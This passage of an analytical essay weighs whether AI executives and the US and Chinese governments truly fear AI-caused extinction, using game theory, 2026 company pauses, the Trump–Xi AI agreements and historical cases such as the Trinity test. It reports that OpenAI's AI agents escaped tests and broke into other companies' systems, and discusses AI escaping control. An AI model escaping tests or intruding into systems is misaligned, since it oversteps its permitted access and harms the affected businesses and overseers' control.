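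The replies were friendly and mostly brief. Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and called it a main topic of recent discussions at OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to let evaluators in. Musk answered "Dario is right", which does not commit him to any particular policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back what they had built. Hassabis also supported the proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

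Musk's distinction matters because holding back a finished model protects the public from misuse and the company from lawsuits, but doesn't protect anyone from a system that escapes while researchers are still building it.

The evaluators are the most useful part of the plan for telling the four reasons apart. A company that wanted a joint slowdown would need to let outsiders see how fast it was going, because companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can trust each other only if they detect cheating quickly. A company that only wanted to look careful would avoid that scrutiny. The companies have partly met this test. According to thezvi, they have let evaluators in but given them less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets. OpenAI has also said that it will publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though this information is competitively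 sensitive.

In the second essay, from November, Amodei made his proposal more specific, calling for a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to improve future ones. Anthropic will meanwhile wait 14 days on its own, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He had thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50 km/h, but now thinks the offer is 85. He thinks the driver has to stop. He supposes, optimistically, that dangerous capabilities are six model generations away. Waiting 14 days after each generation would then add at most 12 weeks, while the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months.

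The gap between the two waiting periods shows how much Anthropic's restraint depends on its rivals. A company in a Stag Hunt would wait longer if everyone had to, but so would a company that cared only about its market share. Anthropic offers only the 14 days unconditionally, and that is too short to show that its leaders put a very high value on avoiding extinction. At most, it shows that they put some value on it, or that waiting two weeks does the company little harm.

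### What the pauses cost

AI agents at OpenAI escaped from tests and broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic had similar but less severe incidents. Both companies then paused some of their work.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety. In September, OpenAI again paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it calls a real competitive cost. Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had, for several weeks, suspended the riskier part of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward.

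These pauses can be explained without fear of extinction. An airline grounds its planes after a crash because another crash would bring lawsuits, inspections and lost customers. OpenAI had just as much reason to stop agents that were attacking other businesses, and a security hole that lets agents escape may also let thieves in. Axios reports that Altman told an interviewer the first break-in was the only security breach he had felt "viscerally". That may well be true, but the pause would have been sensible even if he had felt nothing.

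OpenAI was also short of computers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because its latest model was using so much computing power. Pausing training can free computers for paying customers, so the pause may have been a smaller sacrifice than it appeared. At a staff meeting that month, Altman discussed a voluntary pause that rival laboratories would join, which would have been a smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than pausing alone.

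Later in September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters relayed. Few companies would sell a product that had failed its safety tests, since customers could sue if it harmed them. The decision would be stronger evidence of fear if OpenAI had also stopped using the model internally and abandoned the research behind it.

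Anthropic says there was no accident behind its next delay, which moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei says the company did this to hold itself to a higher standard of safety, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

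Tech Trenches raises several doubts about the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders can't check whether it changed. Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in October, saying it wanted to better protect its model from theft. It also released new products on 22 September and 9 November, so it lost no sales that autumn. The blog still believes Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

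Protection against theft benefits shareholders whether or not AI is dangerous. The delay also came while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, when a reputation for caution was valuable. On the morning the delay became news, its shares rose 7% or 8%. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't prove investors liked the delay, but they clearly weren't alarmed.

Anthropic probably gave up more in an earlier decision. Amodei wrote in October that it had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and so likely lost "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead. Here too the risk was well short of extinction. Axios describes Mythos as able to find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades, and criminals could have used it to break into banks or hospitals. But a purely commercial company might have accepted more of that risk to keep its lead. Of these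 acts, this is the best evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up a competitive advantage for safety, though the harm they wanted to avoid was probably misuse.

None of these pauses is clear evidence that a company fears extinction, because a step that makes a system less likely to kill everyone usually also makes smaller accidents less likely, and those cost companies money. To reveal a fear of extinction, a company would have to pay for a precaution that was useless against any disaster its shareholders could survive, or spend far more on precautions than fear of lawsuits would justify.

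### What a long pause would cost

A long pause would carry such a cost. Anthropic has agreed to pay about $450 billion for computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of the contracts, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. In June the company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to make the payments for two or three years without any income.

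Pausing training wouldn't end Anthropic's income, because customers could keep using its existing models, though they might not do so for long. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, when its latest models disappointed some users and OpenAI's models impressed them. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to build better AI.

Contracts for computing make it harder for AI companies to leave the race, like the burned bridge in Schelling's example, though the companies probably signed them just because they needed computers. If an executive became frightened next year, stopping would cost the company much more than it would have in 2023. The rest of the economy has also come to depend on the race. Axios reports that about 40% of the stock market's value is tied to AI.

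Amodei himself called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap" in his January essay, Quartz reports. But he is freer to accept a loss than an ordinary chief executive, because Anthropic's seven co-founders control a majority of the votes on most matters and shareholders can't easily replace them for doing so. The founders therefore couldn't blame the stock market if Anthropic kept going when doing so had become too dangerous.

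### Believing what it pays to believe

The four reasons assume that an executive's beliefs are fixed, but people often find it easier to believe what suits them. Psychologists call this *motivated reasoning*. Someone who does this believes what they say, but they question evidence that would make them stop more closely than evidence that lets them continue.

Even a small distortion in an executive's estimate of the risk can change the decision. Suppose an executive thinks extinction would be nine times as bad as a safe win would be good, and so should hold back alone at any risk above 10%. If a fair reading of the evidence gives a risk of 12% and the executive reads it as 9%, the company goes ahead. A wish to continue can also affect beliefs about other people. The belief that "if we stop, someone worse will win" is convenient, flattering and very hard to check, and leaders of several rival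 companies have held some version of it.

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible. thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks it is possible, or of how he would find out if he were wrong. thezvi adds that Amodei more or less has to think it is possible, because Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if careful work can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The promise to stop is worth most if the people who judge the evidence lose nothing by concluding that safe development is impossible, which is a reason to give outside evaluators more access than they have had so far.

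Staff departures can have the same effect as motivated reasoning even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose half of a company's 100 researchers think the risk of extinction is 5% and half think it is 25%, for an average of 15%. If 40 of the more worried researchers resign, the average among those who remain is about 8%. The executives then hear from a calmer staff and may conclude that the danger has fallen.

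Resignations are nevertheless among the clearest signs of sincere fear, because the person leaving gives something up. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that AI could kill everyone, and NDTV reported that he went before his equity had vested. He gave up part of the prize, which is hard to explain if he doubted the danger or didn't care about it. His resignation is weaker evidence about his former colleagues. Those who stayed may have wanted the money, thought the danger was smaller, or feared it just as much but believed they could do more about it from inside.

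The public hears from only some of the employees who leave AI companies. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter saying that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. OpenAI had recently dissolved one of its best-known safety teams. Worried researchers under such agreements had to choose between keeping quiet and risking retaliation, so an outsider who counted public warnings would have underestimated how many people inside were afraid.

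## What do the words and actions of governments show?

An AI company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a competitor in the same city. A government can make every company in its territory slow down at once, so it only has to worry about rivals abroad, which for the United States and China mostly means each other.

The leaders of both countries have to weigh the danger that the rival could win and dominate them against the danger that AI could escape control and kill everyone, including their own citizens. A leader who takes both dangers seriously may still race if defeat seems worse or more likely.

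### Losing to a rival or losing control

In May 2025 Ross Douthat of The New York Times asked JD Vance, the American vice president, whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. If China didn't pause too, he said, Americans might find themselves enslaved to Chinese AI.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, Vance would want to race whether or not China paused. His answer fits a Stag Hunt better, since it leaves open the possibility that the United States would pause if China did. But someone who wanted to race regardless would also have reason to give it. If he meant "enslaved" literally, he may think defeat is nearly as bad as extinction, and then almost no catastrophe would be bad enough to make him support a pause without China.

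The administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, that July. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote its promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". They find that the administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would have the goals its makers intended. The plan does recommend research on understanding and controlling AI systems, but it puts winning the race first, as its title suggests.

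Trump has put the same view more bluntly. In September 2026 he proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the country needed only a smart president to rein AI in. Later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

A country wins an AI race only if it can control the AI it builds. Someone who believes Trump's slogan must think AI will be powerful enough to settle the contest between nations and will still be under its builder's control. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. But a leader who dismissed it completely would have little reason to fear China building it first.

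Defeat may also be less terrible than Vance suggested. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a country with far better AI couldn't safely invade a nuclear rival, because it couldn't be sure of destroying all the rival's nuclear weapons. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons around and keep its systems off the internet, and the attacker couldn't test its strike beforehand. A leader who agreed with Fearon would think losing the race was bad but survivable, so a weaker fear of extinction would be enough to make them hold back.

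Even someone who mainly wants to avoid a disaster may favour speed. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because states are unsure what their rivals can do and may misjudge them. A faster, more open race might shorten this period. Miles Brundage replies that rivals in a hurry cut corners on safety, as companies already do. Kreps is mainly worried about war, and her argument gives little reason to hurry if the greater danger is an AI that nobody controls.

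### The price of a safety rule

After meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in November, Trump told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" AI rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

Even a small reduction in the risk of extinction can justify spending trillions of dollars. At the earlier figure of $10 million a life, a safety rule that cost Americans $3.4 trillion would break even if it lowered their risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point.

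| Value destroyed by the rule | Reduction in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 0.03 percentage points |
| $3.4 trillion | 0.1 percentage points |
| $10 trillion | 0.3 percentage points |

Trump could reject such a rule because he thinks the risk is tiny, doubts the rule would reduce it, or expects China to create the same risk anyway. If any of these is true, his remark isn't evidence that he fails to count extinction as a loss to himself. But he compared the rule with lost wealth, not lives, which suggests he wasn't thinking about extinction when he said it.

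He may think about it at other times. On 20 November he told reporters that the trouble with "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, is that "it may be too super". He then announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. But at the same event he repeated that "whoever wins SI wins".

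### What Xi means by control

Xi speaks about control more often. China's account of his September talks with Trump includes a proposal that the two countries jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’*. In November, he told Trump that they should prevent AI's security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

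Misuse and abuse are things that people do, so preventing them wouldn't protect anyone from an AI with goals of its own. "Human control" comes closer to addressing the danger of extinction, but the phrase could also mean that officers should approve military strikes, or that the Communist Party should stay in charge of a technology that spreads information.

Xi would have a reason to say this even if he felt no fear, because China is behind and would gain if the United States slowed down. His words would be better evidence of fear if he offered to limit Chinese companies or let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. The two governments' statements from September don't commit either of them to such limits or inspections.

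Even a Chinese government that feared extinction might keep building AI. If Xi took Trump at his word and expected the United States to race, he would pause only if he would rather let the United States win than have both countries race. China's conduct therefore can't show what Xi would do if the United States stopped.

### A channel and a dialogue

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The table lists what came out of the meetings.

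| Date in 2026 | What they announced | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| 25–26 September | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents | When the channel would start, which incidents it would cover and what each side would share |
| 20 November | Human involvement in military decisions made by AI | How either side would check |
| 20 November | "Joint guardrails" | What they are and when they would begin |

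The two governments described the September agreement in almost the same words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both descriptions. The main difference is that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where China wrote "AI". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The gaps in the first row come from InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

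In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. OpenAI's agents had already broken into other companies' systems that summer. If one broke into a Chinese ministry's systems, a quick explanation from Washington might stop Beijing from treating it as an American attack.

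A government has to know about an incident before it can explain it. Triolo says both countries would need laws requiring AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country warns the other.

A leader who didn't care about extinction would want this channel too, because an accidental war would be a disaster for him. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said before the Shenzhen meeting that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging these methods could matter more for extinction than the channel does, because if American and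 Chinese officials ran the same tests and got the same alarming results, each side would have more reason to believe that the other was afraid.

The rule about military decisions does less to prevent extinction. Frudd reports that Bessent told CNBC the rule had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States "must stay ahead" in the race. Bessent was right to separate the rule from the race, because the rule limits how armies use AI, not what companies build. Requiring an officer's approval wouldn't stop an AI that escaped from a laboratory.

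It would also be hard to check whether either side followed the rule. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors could tell them apart only by looking deep into a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" and agree to make military systems recognisable, for example with special hardware or watermarks.

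Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States and China may not be able to achieve much more for now than September's modest results. He says the United States leads, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This is also the dangerous case in Stafford and colleagues' model, where a trailing state takes the most risks while it still has a real chance of winning.

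### An accord without penalties

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord covers internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

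So a company that broke the accord would risk bad publicity and the president's anger, but no other penalty is certain. In the Chicken example with a D of 100, a lone racer gains 4.5 by breaking a joint pause, so a penalty would have to be larger than that to deter it. This accord doesn't ask for a pause, and as Gan pointed out, it doesn't even limit speed.

American regulators require more than a moral promise before they let an airline fly a new type of passenger plane. If the government believed that AI might kill all its citizens, it would have at least as much reason to require proof of safety. But a voluntary accord is quicker than a law, and a government can start with an accord and pass a law later. The accord would be stronger evidence of the administration's fears if Trump asked Congress to give the auditors the power to stop a project.

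### Has the perceived risk risen?

A government's actions depend on how dangerous its leaders think AI is, even if they are wrong. Karl Mueller makes this point about war in the RAND collection. A leader who thought a rival was about to build an AI that could disarm a nuclear power might attack first, even if no AI could ever do that.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the harm in losing control of AI, so a moratorium may be closer than it looks. More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. In a YouGov poll that year, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. In October 2023 President Biden ordered AI developers to share the results of their safety tests with the government. Twenty-eight countries then signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks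 from the most advanced AI, and Britain and the United States founded institutes to study AI safety.

Trump reversed American policy by revoking Biden's order on the day he took office in January 2025. Soon afterwards, according to Rendall and colleagues, his cost-cutting department moved to dismiss all federal employees still on probation, including most of those working on AI. Nothing had happened to show that AI was safer, but voters had chosen a president who weighed the risk differently.

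Much of the evidence also concerns the likelihood of a catastrophe rather than its severity. Roussel and colleagues fix the likelihood at 15% if a racing state wins, and ask what happens as the severity, C, rises. Almost everyone already knew before the summits that extinction would be bad. The letters and polls mostly show that more people think it could happen.

The argument can survive this objection, because a higher likelihood also favours restraint. Suppose that leaders raise their estimate from 15% to 30% and that racing makes a state no faster than before. With two equal states and the same settings as in the first example, the model's thresholds change as follows:

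| Chance of catastrophe if a racer wins | A joint pause is stable if C is above | Pausing is always best if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 3.1 |

If leaders came to believe the higher figure, they might accept a joint pause without caring any more about extinction than they do now.

Events in 2026 support part of the claim that perceived risk is rising. Trump rejected brakes on AI at the start of the autumn but was promising guardrails by the end. KJZZ reports that he made this promise while facing growing technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. But voters notice outages and survive them, and a president can become much more worried about hackers and failing networks without changing his mind about extinction.

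### Asking officials, or making them play

Roussel and colleagues use polls and surveys of the public and AI researchers, who don't decide whether a country races. Asking officials whether they worry about AI would help only a little, because a worried official might still prefer the risk to defeat.

A better question for officials would be what risk of losing control they would accept to avoid certain defeat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that officials might accept a risk of 10% or more, and compare this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Their figure is a prediction, not a survey result. If an official accepted a 10% risk solely to avoid defeat, we could infer that the official thought extinction at most ten times as bad as losing. An official who refused even a 1% risk would have to think it more than a hundred times as bad.

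In crisis games, people make decisions as if they were a government. In Intelligence Rising, teams play states and AI companies over several imagined years of AI progress. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe 43 of these games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). The facilitators saw races make the imagined world less stable. They also saw players reach international agreements and then struggle to keep them.

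We would expect this in a Stag Hunt with poor inspections, but a game with different payoffs could look the same. The designers of a crisis game choose how dangerous the imagined AI is and what it takes to win. The players know they will go home afterwards, so they may take risks they would never take with their own lives. They may also be more careful than real leaders, because stopping would not lose them an election or a fortune. Crisis games are better at showing how an agreement might break down than at measuring how much anyone fears death.

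### Elections, advisers and short horizons

A government can fail to protect its citizens' lives even if nearly all of them want that protection. In polling by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop it until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But few people vote on this question alone. In the 2026 midterm elections, voters in both parties opposed the unlimited growth of data centres, and KJZZ traces local criticism of the centres to noise and environmental damage. Trump said that communities should make the companies pay.

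A president's opponents can also blame him at the next election if he slows AI and China takes the lead, but there won't be a next election if he doesn't slow it and everyone dies. Roussel and colleagues accept that a ruling party's struggle to stay in power can lead it to act against the country's long-term interest, but their model leaves this out.

A leader's time in office can be much shorter than the period of danger. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each of the next ten years. The total risk is almost 10%, but only about 2% falls in the first two years, which is roughly what remains of Trump's term. A president who cared only about his time in office would ignore about four-fifths of the danger. If the risk began in the third year, he would ignore all of it. But the drawbacks of slowing down would begin at once.

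Leaders who fear their own death look further ahead than leaders who fear losing office, because they hope to live on after they leave. But Trump is 80 and Xi is 73, so neither can expect to see most of the years that a child alive today would lose in an extinction. They would count those years as a loss only if they cared about the child.

A deal between Trump and Xi may not outlast them, since both are old. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would "never have a problem" while both were in charge, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. A Chinese official deciding how much to give up for an agreement would have to consider what the next president will think of it.

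A government can act as if it were indifferent to extinction even if none of its officials are, because the people around a leader want different things. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent takes a harder line. Bessent also leads the talks on shared risks, and his department helped to draft new restrictions on chips just before the Shenzhen meeting. In September the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. Less than two months later, Trump agreed that humans should take part in AI's military decisions.

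Governments also learn about AI largely from the companies that build it. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg called for measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Bessent has said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, a position that also suits the laboratories' investors. Rendall and colleagues compare this with past cases in which groups that were better informed than the government and stood to gain from rivalry exaggerated a foreign threat.

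The companies don't all give the same advice. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, wanted to sell chips to China. Amodei and more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked Washington for a way to slow down. Since the White House heard these warnings too, what companies told it can't fully explain its decision to keep racing.

### Is there a race at all?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, writes that the idea of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, think that some of these actors believe the idea and that others may exaggerate the threat on purpose.

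Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to agree. Neither the US nor China keeps its AI work as secret as the nuclear powers kept their bombs. China doesn't talk or behave in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. And Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports, allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be strange in a race for survival.

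The export argument is weaker now than when it was made. In November the United States tightened its restrictions, and Trump said he wanted China to get only older chips. China may also look restrained only because it can't buy enough chips. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, points to Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who has announced a path to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. This is one company's plan and not national policy, but the American race also began with companies.

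If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, American leaders may be making the same mistake as Stag Hunt players who expect the worst of each other. Vance said he couldn't be sure that the United States would pause, because China might not. If China isn't racing to superintelligence yet, the United States could slow down at less risk than he fears, at least until Chinese companies catch up. An American president who says that the winner takes everything gives Chinese leaders a reason to start racing, and Americans could then cite China's effort as proof that they had been right.

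## How were earlier decisions made when everyone could have died?

Nobody has yet had to decide whether to switch on a superintelligence, but people have made other decisions that they feared could destroy the world. We have detailed records of three cases: the building of the first atomic bomb, the Cuban missile crisis, and the start-up of a particle collider near New York.

| | Atomic bomb, 1942–45 | Cuba, 1962 | Collider, 1999–2000 |
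|---|---|---|---|
| Feared disaster | The atmosphere catches fire | Nuclear war | The Earth turns into "strange matter" |
| Who raised it | A physicist on the project | Both governments | A physicist replying to a magazine reader |
| Who estimated it | Physicists on the project | The leaders, by judgement | Physicists chosen by the laboratory |
| Limit on acceptable risk | Disputed | None | None |
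| Who could have stopped | The project's leaders and their government | Either leader, though not alone | The laboratory and its government |
| Rivalry | Strong | Strong | Weak |

### Setting fire to the air

In 1942 about eight physicists met in Berkeley to work on the theory of an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the bomb would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the bomb made the air hot enough, this reaction might spread until the whole atmosphere had burned.

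Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of Los Alamos, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton drove him to a lake where they could talk in secret. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, another of the physicists, started calculating. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe says he found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and quickly convinced the others.

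A fire in the air can spread only if the burning part produces energy faster than it loses it, mostly as radiation. Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, compared the two rates in a classified report. Where they lacked data, they assumed the worst, for instance that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. At the most dangerous temperature, losses were only about 1.6 times gains, but no bomb then planned could heat enough air that far. They still called for more work because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

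They wrote this report in 1946, the year after the first bomb test. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) says that the physicists could not rule out ignition before the test. Bethe remembered it differently, telling Horgan that the answer had been "absolutely clear" beforehand and that during the test he worried only that a part he had helped design might fail. Enrico Fermi jokingly offered bets that night on whether the atmosphere would burn, though nobody would have survived to collect on a bet that it would.

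Bethe was right that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but confident physicists can be wrong. Polborn points out that a model of the explosion gives a probability of either 0 or 1, so the risk is that the model is mistaken. His example is a later hydrogen bomb that exploded with two and a half times the expected force because its designers wrongly thought that one ingredient, lithium-7, would hardly react.

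### Three in a million

Compton described his talk with Oppenheimer in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*. They agreed that nobody should make the bomb unless calculations firmly showed that it could not explode the air or the sea. He wrote that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

The rule in the memoir has no numerical limit. One appeared in March 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published a conversation with Compton in *American Weekly*. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints part of it, including the line about the Nazis. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, but the calculated chance was slightly less. Later writers have sometimes misquoted the limit. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times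 stricter.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any calculation could have produced such a figure. The 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which to calculate one. When Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had probably made it up "off the top of his head". Bethe had earlier said that Buck "completely misunderstood" Compton. Kent infers that Compton did give the figure, because he never corrected Buck. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since Compton died only three years after the article appeared and may not have wanted to argue with a magazine.

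Even an invented limit can show how much risk its inventor would accept. Someone with no rival who would accept a risk of at most three in a million thinks extinction is about 333,000 times as bad as success would be good, which makes it a very large but finite loss. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone meant about 7,000 expected deaths. The Second World War killed that many people about every six hours. If only living people count, the limit would have been easy to defend for a bomb that shortened the war by a day. Polborn suggests that a more realistic estimate of the risk might have been 1%, or 23 million expected deaths.

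Compton's rule also never required him to give up the bomb while he believed that Germany was building one. He may have been entirely sincere about stopping, but the project continued while the physicists calculated, and their answer allowed it to go on.

### What the rival was doing

Compton doesn't mention one way that rivalry with Germany made the question harder. If nitrogen could burn, a German bomb would ignite it just as an American one would, so an American halt would save nobody unless Germany stopped too. In Tan's model of preemption, this reasoning leads both sides to go ahead, whereas Compton's rule was to stop anyway.

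His best hope would have been to show the Germans a proof that the air would burn. Their physicists could have checked it without having to trust the Americans.

Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a nuclear reaction would stay under control, and got no final answer. According to Speer's memoirs, which Polborn quotes, Hitler heard of the danger and was "plainly not delighted" that the earth under his rule might turn into a glowing star. Polborn thinks this contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue the bomb.

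Speer's own account gives more weight to how long the project would take. He writes that he dropped it in 1942 after the physicists told him they would need at least three or four years. He also recalls Hitler joking that scientists might one day set the globe on fire, but that he himself wouldn't live to see it. Someone who expects to be dead before a disaster has no selfish reason to prevent it. Speer published this account in 1969, after twenty years in prison for war crimes, and nobody can check his version of private talks with Hitler.

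The Americans were therefore competing with a country that had largely stopped trying to build a bomb. By the end of 1944 their intelligence officers had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos for this reason, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945 and the test took place in July, so fear of a German bomb explains why the project began but not why it continued to the end.

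### Thirteen days in October

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove them. Textbooks often use the crisis as an example of the game of Chicken.

Both leaders spoke of war as a loss to themselves. Kennedy told Americans that in a nuclear war even the fruits of victory would be "ashes in our mouth". In terms of the simple models, W would be worth nothing. He added that the United States would not shrink from the risk if it had to face it. Khrushchev wrote to him on 26 October that only "lunatics or suicides" would start such a war. He compared the crisis to a knot in a rope that tightened as the two of them pulled.

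Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen reports in *Kennedy* (1965) that the president afterwards put the odds of war at between one in three and even. Suppose Kennedy knowingly ran a one-in-three risk to make Khrushchev give in, and backing down would have been as bad for him as winning was good. The formula for brinkmanship then implies that he thought war at most five times as bad as winning was good. It is hard to believe he valued his country's survival so little. More likely, he gave the odds loosely, or thought backing down would only bring on a worse crisis later, perhaps over Berlin.

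Both leaders made concessions. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and secretly to remove American missiles from Turkey. He also rejected his generals' advice to bomb the missile sites in Cuba, and did not retaliate when a Soviet crew shot down an American plane on 27 October. Khrushchev's retreat hurt him politically, and Cuba was among his colleagues' complaints when they removed him from power two years later.

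These are much better evidence of fear than Compton's rule, because both men accepted a political loss to lower the risk. Each could lower it because his choices affected the chance of war.

Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev fully understood the danger. Kennedy did not know that the Soviet forces in Cuba had nearly a hundred short-range nuclear warheads, which they might have used against an American invasion. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, learned this only in 1992. On 27 October, American ships near Cuba dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. It carried a nuclear torpedo, and neither leader knew what was happening aboard. By one crew member's account, the exhausted captain ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm him down. Other accounts differ on how close the captain came to firing it.

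The Soviet crew that shot down the plane had also acted without permission from Moscow. Khrushchev could have feared war and still been unable to prevent one that a subordinate started. A nuclear war in 1962 would probably have left many people alive, so the crisis is evidence of how two leaders treated the possible loss of their own countries, not human extinction.

### A collider and its reviewers

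Brookhaven National Laboratory built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider to smash gold nuclei together. In 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter asking whether the collider could create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but he mentioned another theoretical danger, a strangelet, and called that disaster "not plausible". *The Black Hole Case* (2009) observes that his reply, meant to calm the public, seems to have started the scare.

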